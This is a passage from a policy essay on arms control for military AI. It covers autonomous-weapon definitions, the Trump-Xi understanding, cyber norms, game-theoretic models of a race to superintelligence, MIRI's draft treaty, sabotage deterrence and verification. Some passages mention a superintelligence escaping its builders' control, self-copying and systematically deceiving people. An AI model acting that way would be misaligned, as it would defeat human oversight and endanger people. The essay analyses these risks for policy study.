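State A could keep its interceptor drones under these rules. But State B mainly worried that the same drones could hit its radar stations, and the ICRC lists military radars among the permitted targets. The proposal is meant to protect people caught up in a war and may do that well, but it would do much less for a government that fears losing its defences on the first day.

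It might still remove some reasons to arm. Cheap drones that hunt individual people would be useful for killing a rival's commanders in the first hour of a war, and a government that expects this has a reason to strike first. The ban on unpredictable weapons could prevent some accidents between patrols, but this would be difficult because a state can test its drones against its own aircraft but not against a rival's, whose software is secret. Two systems that each passed every test at home could still behave unexpectedly when they meet.

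### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Experts from member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for three years and finished in September 2026. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

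Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but did not adopt them. Defining weapons by what they can do avoids a weakness of the ban on blinding lasers, which depends on what the designers intended, but it also covers weapons that states regard as purely defensive. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a crew would be too slow. In automatic mode, these guns probably meet the definition.

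That wouldn't make the guns illegal, since the definition only determines which weapons the rules apply to. Turkey still sought to protect such systems by putting on record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a human has approved beforehand. It added that human control need not be constant.

Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on the orders that officers give. It does if they name only a class of targets and let the weapon find them, but apparently not if they choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation. A's interceptor could therefore be an autonomous weapon one day, when its orders are to destroy any attack drone it finds, and an ordinary one the next, when an officer sends it after a particular group of drones. B would see the same aircraft doing much the same thing on both days.

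### Wide support and a veto

In a UN vote in October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, but fewer want a treaty. Nearly 100 had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) gives a stricter count of 76 countries in favour of negotiations in September. Of these, 70 were members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority of its 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus.

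The table gives the main positions before the CCW's review conference in November. The governments' entries come from their statements at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| **United States** | More work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
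| **Russia** | No new bans or restrictions. Each state would decide how humans control its weapons |
| **China** | A new mandate that every member could accept |
| **India** | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| **Austria** | Negotiations on a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones |
| **France** | Bans on some systems and rules for others, ideally through negotiations |
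| **Britain** | A new mandate with broad support |
| **Human Rights Watch** | A binding treaty that combines bans and regulations |

China's statement commits it to very little. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them extremely narrowly, as weapons that are lethal and indiscriminate, operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be switched off, and can learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all these features to count, China would give up nothing by accepting the ban, and other states would not be reassured by it.

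Before their last session, the experts had already dropped the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Their draft also lacked the ban it had proposed on weapons that target people. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States and Russia then insisted on further changes. The final report no longer mentioned design and development, or the predictability and reliability of the weapons, which the ICRC had called essential. It kept the definition, the requirement for human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war.

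*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed in November. Løvold supports a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.

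On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding and does not require it to ban anything. The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, since either can veto any later move towards binding rules.

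Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere, as campaigners did with land mines. South Africa and South Korea had warned against splitting the talks. A treaty among willing states could stigmatise these weapons, but it would not bind the countries whose rivalry is driving their development. The mine ban is a discouraging example. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had accepted a complete ban in calmer years, decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

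### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this. Russia was not part of the statement, and no treaty followed.

The steps before a nuclear launch are harder to classify than the launch itself, which is a single, unmistakable act. Suppose software shows a president that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends a response. He has about ten minutes to decide and no other source of information. If he approves the launch, a human has made the decision, but with almost no chance to check whether the software is wrong.

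The United States had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That seems to include warning of an attack. Britain and France joined it in a similar promise that year. The first version of an American-led declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, asked other countries to make the same promise, but the final version that November left nuclear weapons out. The wording Xi accepted in 2024 mentions only the decision itself, so it is the narrowest of these promises.

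The promise could still reassure a rival somewhat, because a person may catch a warning system's mistake. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. But a rival cannot check whether the promise is being kept. Few rulers would want to give the launch decision to a machine anyway, so the selection problem that affects the laser ban is at least as bad here.

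A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might want to automate its launch decision, because an automatic response would guarantee retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders after the leadership was dead, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take part. Defenders of such systems argue that they calm a crisis, since leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. The obvious objection is that nobody could correct a mistake by a fully automatic system. A country with few missiles and vulnerable leaders would give up the most under a ban on automatic launch, so it has the strongest reason to refuse one.

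### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss military AI more broadly. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, neither government explicitly mentioned their competition over technology in its account of the talks, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on AI in war.

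In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The understanding between Trump and Xi therefore covers the AI that armies have now, as well as anything more powerful that may come later.

Bessent described it in several ways that mean different things. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. That would require A to have a person take part every time an interceptor picked a target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would probably not restrict A's interceptors. Later he said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A general's order to begin would satisfy that version, even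 if machines made every choice afterwards.

He did not say what makes an action major. Shooting down one drone is presumably minor and bombing a capital is major, but a border defence might carry out a thousand minor actions in a night. The meaning of such a loose word can stretch in the way Schelling described.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's remarks are one minister's summary of a conversation, whereas in 2024 each government published the promise itself. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Reuters mentioned that meeting only in connection with trade.

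The understanding may still be useful because it gives two governments that openly compete over AI a shared phrase to argue about. American officials can ask their Chinese counterparts what they think "major" means. For now, though, Beijing would be unwise to cut its defences because of the understanding.

### Why cyber operations are the hardest case

In cyber operations, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can be used for defence, to repair them, or for attack, to break in through them. A drone can at least be recognised by sight, but nobody can tell from the model which use its owner intends.

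The operations themselves are just as ambiguous, because spying and sabotage begin with the same steps. A government may break into a rival's networks to read its plans and get early warning of an attack. The rival can't tell whether the intruder only means to spy, and even one who does could later decide to do damage.

States have tried to limit what their hackers may damage. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for China had hidden in the networks of American energy and water companies, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. If the agencies were right, the hackers had prepared to do damage that the norm forbids but had not yet done any, so China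 could argue that it had not technically broken the norm.

If states banned the intrusions themselves, a government that found hidden code in its power grid would have stronger evidence that an attack was planned. Suppose country A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that country B is planning an attack. B would hide code in A's power grid with a probability of 90 percent if it were planning one, and 60 percent if it only wanted to spy or be able to retaliate. Finding the code would raise A's estimate only to about 27 percent. If both countries had banned intrusions into power grids, and a B with no plans to attack would break the ban only 5 percent of the time, finding the code would raise A's estimate to about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule about targets might work better here than a rule about tools.

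Even this rule has problems that a ban on visible weapons would not have. Country A has to find the code and then work out that country B put it there, rather than a criminal gang or a third country trying to start a quarrel. Accusing B may also reveal how country A found the code.

Probably few major powers would accept a ban on AI for cyber attack, because they would lose much of their ability to spy. The ban may also be unnecessary. *Deception and Detection* (2026), a paper in the journal *International Security*, argues that AI helps cyber defence more than offence. This is plausible, since an intruder usually has to stay hidden and software can monitor a whole network continuously. If so, Jervis's theory implies that the security dilemma would become milder without any agreement, and a broad ban on AI in cyber operations could make matters worse by taking tools away from defenders.

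But an advantage for defence overall would not protect everyone. An attacker can pass over a large bank that checks its systems with the newest models and choose a hospital that has not updated its machines for years. Governments may also not believe that defence has the advantage. In the same interview, Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Chinese officials think the same about American models, each side's defence requires a lead that only one of them can have.

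### Reviewing each weapon instead

The United States has a case-by-case rule for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden missile or drone attacks.

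The table applies the rules to A's drones. The entries are inferences from the rules' wording and do not cover other law, such as the UN Charter's ban on starting a war.

| What A's drones do | Red Cross proposal | Shenzhen: "any military decisions" | Shenzhen: "major" actions | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoot down an attack drone over a base** | Legal | A human must take part | Probably legal | Legal, perhaps without senior review |
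| **Find and destroy a radar station** | Legal | A human must take part | Unclear | Legal after senior review |
| **Hunt individual soldiers** | Banned | A human must take part | Probably legal on a small scale | Legal after senior review |
| **Attack all of B's radars at once, on a general's order** | Legal | Unclear | Legal if the general's order is enough | Legal after senior review |

B would most fear what the last row describes, and none of the rules clearly prevents it. Each rule deals with how much a machine may decide, but B fears how much A can destroy before anyone can respond. An equally fast attack would frighten B just as much if humans directed every step.

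The directive's advantage is that a major military power accepted it while keeping the defences it wanted. It should also make American weapons less likely to malfunction, which benefits other countries too. But the directive is only one government's policy, and that government can rewrite it. The reviews take place in secret. The Pentagon can also waive them in cases of urgent military need, so the rule is weakest during a tense rivalry, when other countries would most want it to hold.

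The American-led declaration of 2023 spread a similar approach. It asked governments to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train their operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty countries endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. Most of the endorsers were American allies or partners, which already had little to fear from each other.

States can also use political agreements to prepare for accidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a communication channel for serious incidents. If a software fault sent one state's drone across another's border, the first state could use such a channel to explain the fault before the other responded. The arrangement is similar to the Incidents at Sea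 agreement.

It is unclear, though, which AI incidents the new channel covers or what the two governments would tell each other. The channel also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers.

A and B could combine such a channel with a ban. Under the earlier ban on small armed drones, a false alarm alone could lead A to arm. If B could quickly explain a sighting, and A had some reason to believe the explanation, a false alarm would be less likely to start the build-up the ban was meant to prevent.

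## Would a ban on superintelligence end a race or start a new contest?

Unlike with most weapons, a state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, so the state would have reason to fear its own project. Some people conclude that rivals could agree to ban it, since neither side would gain much by cheating. Others think the first country to build it would dominate the rest, so no government could safely hold back.

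### When winning is dangerous too

In their trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put survival first and understand what is at stake, and that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They take these assumptions from supporters of racing without defending them, and argue that racing is a mistake if the assumptions are true.

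If China believed an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the project's data centres before the work was finished. The United States could try to keep the work secret, but Chinese spies might still get in, and China could then copy the work and keep pace. Keeping the spies out would give China more reason to attack.

A decisive advantage would also have to come from a sudden jump in ability, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up. A sudden jump would leave engineers little time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners could help a few of them overthrow their own government.

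In the model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A should therefore hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that B will, whereas in the earlier stag hunt it had to be two-thirds sure. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because they assume a state would gain little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would have to be 50 percent sure.

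They give another example to show how the odds of losing control affect the choice. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it, because 10 percent is the lower risk. It would hold back if it put the risk of losing control at 30 percent, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent.

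Progress in safety could make a ban harder to keep. In the example, if engineers reduced the risk of losing control to 2 percent, the agreement would have to keep the chance of a Chinese project below 2 percent to stop the United States from building. The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and the more optimistic one will be more tempted to build.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". If he is right, the leading state has a reason to race even when it does not fear its rivals. By building superintelligence first, it could protect itself permanently, impose its terms on others and enjoy the medical and economic benefits sooner.

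In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then try to refute it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field. The table compares their numbers with Katzke and Futerman's. The last row follows from the numbers above it.

| What happens | Value to A: Katzke and Futerman | Value to A: the case for racing | Value to A: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
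|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **How sure A must be that B will hold back** | About 11% | A races even if it is certain | 100%, and then A has no preference |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between the two states because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and the loss of control. They lower the value of one state racing alone because they doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead. AI may improve in steps that are each too small to be decisive, and followers can learn from the leader or steal its models.

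Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in a narrow sense. On their revised numbers, A does equally well either way if B holds back and does better by racing if B races, so racing is still A's better choice if there is any chance that B will race. This result depends only on the order of the numbers, which is all they intend to matter.

Their case therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, A would hold back once it was more than 50 percent sure that B would too. They also point out that B's choice isn't fixed, because a country that starts racing may convince its rival to race too.

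### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide agreement that could last for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

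In Article I, each country promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" it. This second restriction matters more because a company might create superintelligence by accident, whereas the ban on blinding lasers could target weapons designed to blind. Nobody knows how much more progress superintelligence would take, so Scher and colleagues want governments to stop well short of it.

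They draw the line mainly by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No permission needed | About a week on 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. The set cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | The developer reports the run beforehand and uses only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing | Up to two years on the same chips |
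| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Forbidden without an exemption | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| **Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP** | Forbidden without an exemption | A tenth of the main limit |

Anyone who trains above the limit without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their aim. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove intent, but the ban also covers a lot of ordinary AI. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could train a new general model of that size for teaching, translation or office work without permission.

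The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, though the United States or China could veto them. The proposal therefore combines a categorical ban at the top with case-by-case rules below it and for exceptions.

The draft could also set off a rush to train bigger models before it took effect, because it allows models trained earlier to stay in use. This is an inference from the rules, but the incentive is strong, since a country that finished a very large model the day before the ban began could keep it, and its rivals could not lawfully train an equal.

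### Why the ban reaches into research

A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If this continued, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty began would take 10²² FLOP just over four years later, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors.

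The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods of training across scattered computers. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Work on drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

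That condition will be hard to apply, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a chatbot. Officials would have to judge many projects individually, as they do when deciding whether an anthrax culture is for a vaccine or a weapon. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and hope to keep the limits narrow. But they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware, so small projects would be among the hardest to judge.

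Another weakness of their plan has probably grown since they wrote it. The plan focuses on the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing ones did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If existing models could do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used them. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might need those more intrusive rules from the start.

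### Who would enforce it

Under the draft, countries first apply ordinary pressure, such as sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans. If these fail, Article XII allows a country with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to sabotage it by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy the hardware by military force. The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation if it is measured. A country may leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Others may still attack it if it starts a forbidden project.

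An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would rule on violations. It would act by consensus, and the draft doesn't bar a member accused of cheating from taking part in the decision, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The other would then have to accept the suspected violation or attack a nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes show that governments will attack a weaker country's programme, which is much less dangerous than attacking another major power's. They are poor evidence that agreeing to Article XII would lead China to accept the bombing of one of its data centres.

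This kind of enforcement could also prolong a security dilemma. If A may have to destroy B's data centres at short notice, it needs missiles and cyber weapons that can reach them. B cannot be sure that A would use these only to enforce the treaty. Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement is unnecessary, because states that understood the danger would not want to cheat and would know that a race could lead to war. If they are right, the treaty could do without Article XII, but its drafters at MIRI want to deter governments that do not see the danger.

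### Outcome, capability or computing power

A ban could be defined by the disaster it is meant to prevent, by what a model can do, or by how much computing went into the model. The table lists the main problems with each definition, some of which are inferred.

| Defined by | Too broad | Too narrow | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Might cover any model whose limits nobody knows | Misses AI that could win a war without threatening human survival | The wording lasts, but the proof may come too late |
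| **Measured capability** | Catches skills that defenders need | Misses abilities that nobody thought to test | A better way of prompting a model can reveal new abilities after it has passed |
| **Training compute** | Catches large, harmless models | Misses small military systems | Weakens as training becomes more efficient |

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong objects to such definitions because a rule that takes effect only after the disaster would leave nobody to enforce it. The draft partly escapes this objection because its compute limits apply long before then. But its definition excludes an AI that could disable B's nuclear forces but not destroy humanity. B would be terrified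 of such an AI, so this gap matters for an arms race.

The lawyer would rather ban dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically, than limit computing power. The lawyer thinks companies would find legal ways around a compute limit, much as multinationals avoid tax. The lawyer cites nuclear rules as a model, including the standard that treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. But that standard is based on the amount of an ingredient, so it resembles a limit on computing power more than a test of what a weapon can do.

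Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If a government has to wait for test results, the developer will already have built the system the government wanted to prevent.

Measured abilities also have peaceful uses. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A ban on models with that ability would have kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but also from the people who repair the software.

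Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise compute limits on different grounds, arguing in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has mistaken a model's size for its danger. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware far weaker than a top AI chip. Someone in China has compiled a set of images for training software to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers, a task that would not need a giant model either.

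These examples show how much of an arms race MIRI's treaty would allow. A could keep its interceptors, and B could train software to hunt A's radars, while both obeyed the ban on superintelligence. This is not a failure of the treaty, since it is not meant to stop small military systems.

Gupta and Reddie also warn that governments can easily renegotiate a numerical limit if they have not agreed what harm it is meant to prevent. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule on AI exports based largely on computing power. Within four months a new administration said it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. MIRI's limits would be harder to loosen permanently, because both the United States and China would have to consent.

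Gupta and Reddie propose defining "weaponization" by a system's effects, so that it covers AI that someone deliberately uses, or could immediately use, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, among other things. A's interceptors would easily fit that definition. Gupta and Reddie intend it for export controls and disclosure rules, where a broad definition may be useful. A complete ban based on it would forbid much of what modern armies already do with AI.

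### Would China cheat and gain?

Dodge and Hochberg, who attack AI arms control in a piece published by the National Institute for Public Policy, think China would gain from a treaty partly because they expect it to cheat. They also say China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up, especially if it was cheating.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a cheater would endanger itself, so it would want to cheat only if it thought the other side was cheating. The disagreement is over whether Chinese leaders believe they could control a secret project. If they think they would probably lose control of it, they have little reason to start. If they think they could control it, successfully breaking the ban might be worth more to them than breaking any earlier treaty, and Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the United States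 would need very good monitoring to deter them.

The claim that a freeze favours China is weaker if both sides comply. American companies could keep their existing models, while Chinese companies could not lawfully train new ones to match them. Even so, Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The lead would be less valuable to the United States if it could not extend it.

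Dodge and Hochberg's other main criticism is that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief and then an email scam, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They conclude that AI is a general-purpose technology and that inspectors cannot count and cap it like missiles. They say the AI model Claude largely drafted the section that makes this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.

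Katzke and Futerman accept much of this for AI in general and expect broad AI treaties to fail. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need enormous data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. This distinction has become harder to draw, since companies that openly aim for superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers. But enforcing a treaty that limits training means establishing how much training a data centre is doing, which is a narrower problem than sorting legal briefs from scams.

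Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China the chips, manufacturing tools and expertise it needs, rather than negotiate a treaty. They cite estimates that the allies' advantage could last five to ten years. But their own evidence shows that existing chip controls are being evaded. Singapore has charged three men over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Denial could slow China, but it is also the kind of measure that would convince Beijing it was in a race for survival.

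Leahy and Alfour work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they would welcome one country banning superintelligence by itself, but they oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, because data centres also support the economy and the armed forces. They propose that limits on these "precursors" take effect only after enough countries have joined an agreement. This would remove the risk of stopping alone, though a country could still join and then cheat.

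Neither the American nor the Chinese government's official AI plan amounts to a ban on superintelligence. The American plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dodge and Hochberg wrote a year later that the United States was still publicly committed to that goal. In its plan, published the same month as the American one, China called for international cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, as Bessent described it, concerned human involvement in military decisions, so both countries could keep it and still train models of any size.

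### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another way to stop a race. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each power would be ready to wreck any project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, beginning with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would think such a project worth starting.

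MAIM doesn't require rivals to sign a treaty, but it also lacks an agreed limit. Each government would decide for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous, and it might not learn the rival's limit until its own project had crossed it. MIRI's draft relies on similar threats but states the limit in advance. Schelling's reasoning about focal points implies that a published limit should be safer, provided that both sides can tell when someone has crossed it.

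Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay progress but not stop it for good, because better methods and chips would eventually make the big data centres unnecessary. They also worry that if companies learn to protect their projects from hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there. They do not reject the idea, since a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater.

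### Warning each other without a limit

A more modest arrangement would let both countries build what they liked but require them to tell each other about it. Scher and colleagues include such steps in a possible path towards their treaty. The United States and China would set up secure channels between senior officials, confidentially describe their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centres each year, and give notice before very large training runs. Scher and colleagues treat these steps as preparation for a cap, but the two governments could adopt them without going on to agree one.

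Warnings would help most when the fear was mistaken. If A saw a new data centre and suspected a secret weapons project, B could explain that it was for a commercial service and offer evidence. The channel the two countries agreed to in September 2026 might carry such messages, if training runs count as incidents.

A truthful warning could also make things worse. If B announced a training run that A thought might give B a decisive advantage, A would learn that it had a few months left to catch up, steal the model or attack. Notice of a missile test is reassuring because one test rarely changes who would win a war, but notice of a training run would be as reassuring only if neither side thought a single run could change that.

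## Could a ban on an AI capability be verified?

If state B announces a training run, state A still has to find out whether B is carrying out another in secret. Every limit on AI raises a question like this, and some of these questions are much harder to answer. Outsiders can find a large building full of AI chips and can sometimes watch a drone, but they can't see what software the chips or the drone are running.

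### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how the civilian uses of a technology hinder arms control. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They counted 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed so much over time.

They scored each episode high or low on distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. The score is high if the two versions look different, people build and deploy them differently, and converting one into the other takes a long time. They also scored integration, meaning how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology and how cheap it is. Integration matters because an inspector checking a widespread technology will also see many other things.

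| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Both led to agreements. | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. Three led to agreements, two of them with intrusive inspections. |
| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. All led to agreements, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries. | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons and drones since 2006. One led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. |

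Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box the "dead zone". States reached agreements in only one of its five episodes, compared with 21 of the 24 in the other boxes.

How easily a limit on a technology can be verified may change as the technology changes. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspecting both programs. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 missile agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts could by then tell the two kinds of rocket apart mainly because the rockets had changed. Both explanations are probably needed, since the analysts still relied on satellite photographs of the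 silos.

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States said it would never use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores in the study. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone, and only chemical weapons have a treaty with inspections. So widespread civilian use doesn't always prevent verification. But even the chemical treaty's strongest tool, the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, has never been used, according to *Verifying International Agreements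 on AI* (2025).

AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the study leaves out those that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still predict that controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because the signs of military use would be in the code and states would not want to show it to a rival.

Many bans on AI would also need a finer distinction than the military-civilian one they scored. They rate lasers as easy to distinguish because military lasers differ from civilian ones, but the ban on blinding lasers depends on telling one military laser from another. Likewise, State B knows that State A's interceptor drones are military, but it needs to know whether a person or the software chooses their targets.

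### Where AI falls on the scale

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates the parts of an AI system by distinguishability, meaning how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones. It rates algorithms very low, training data low, computing power low to medium and military hardware high. A company can cheaply adapt a general model from planning deliveries to planning army supplies, but it cannot easily turn a cargo ship into a destroyer. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models.

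That seems right for destroyers and large missiles. It is less convincing for small drones, which Vaynman and Volpe put in the dead zone because many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

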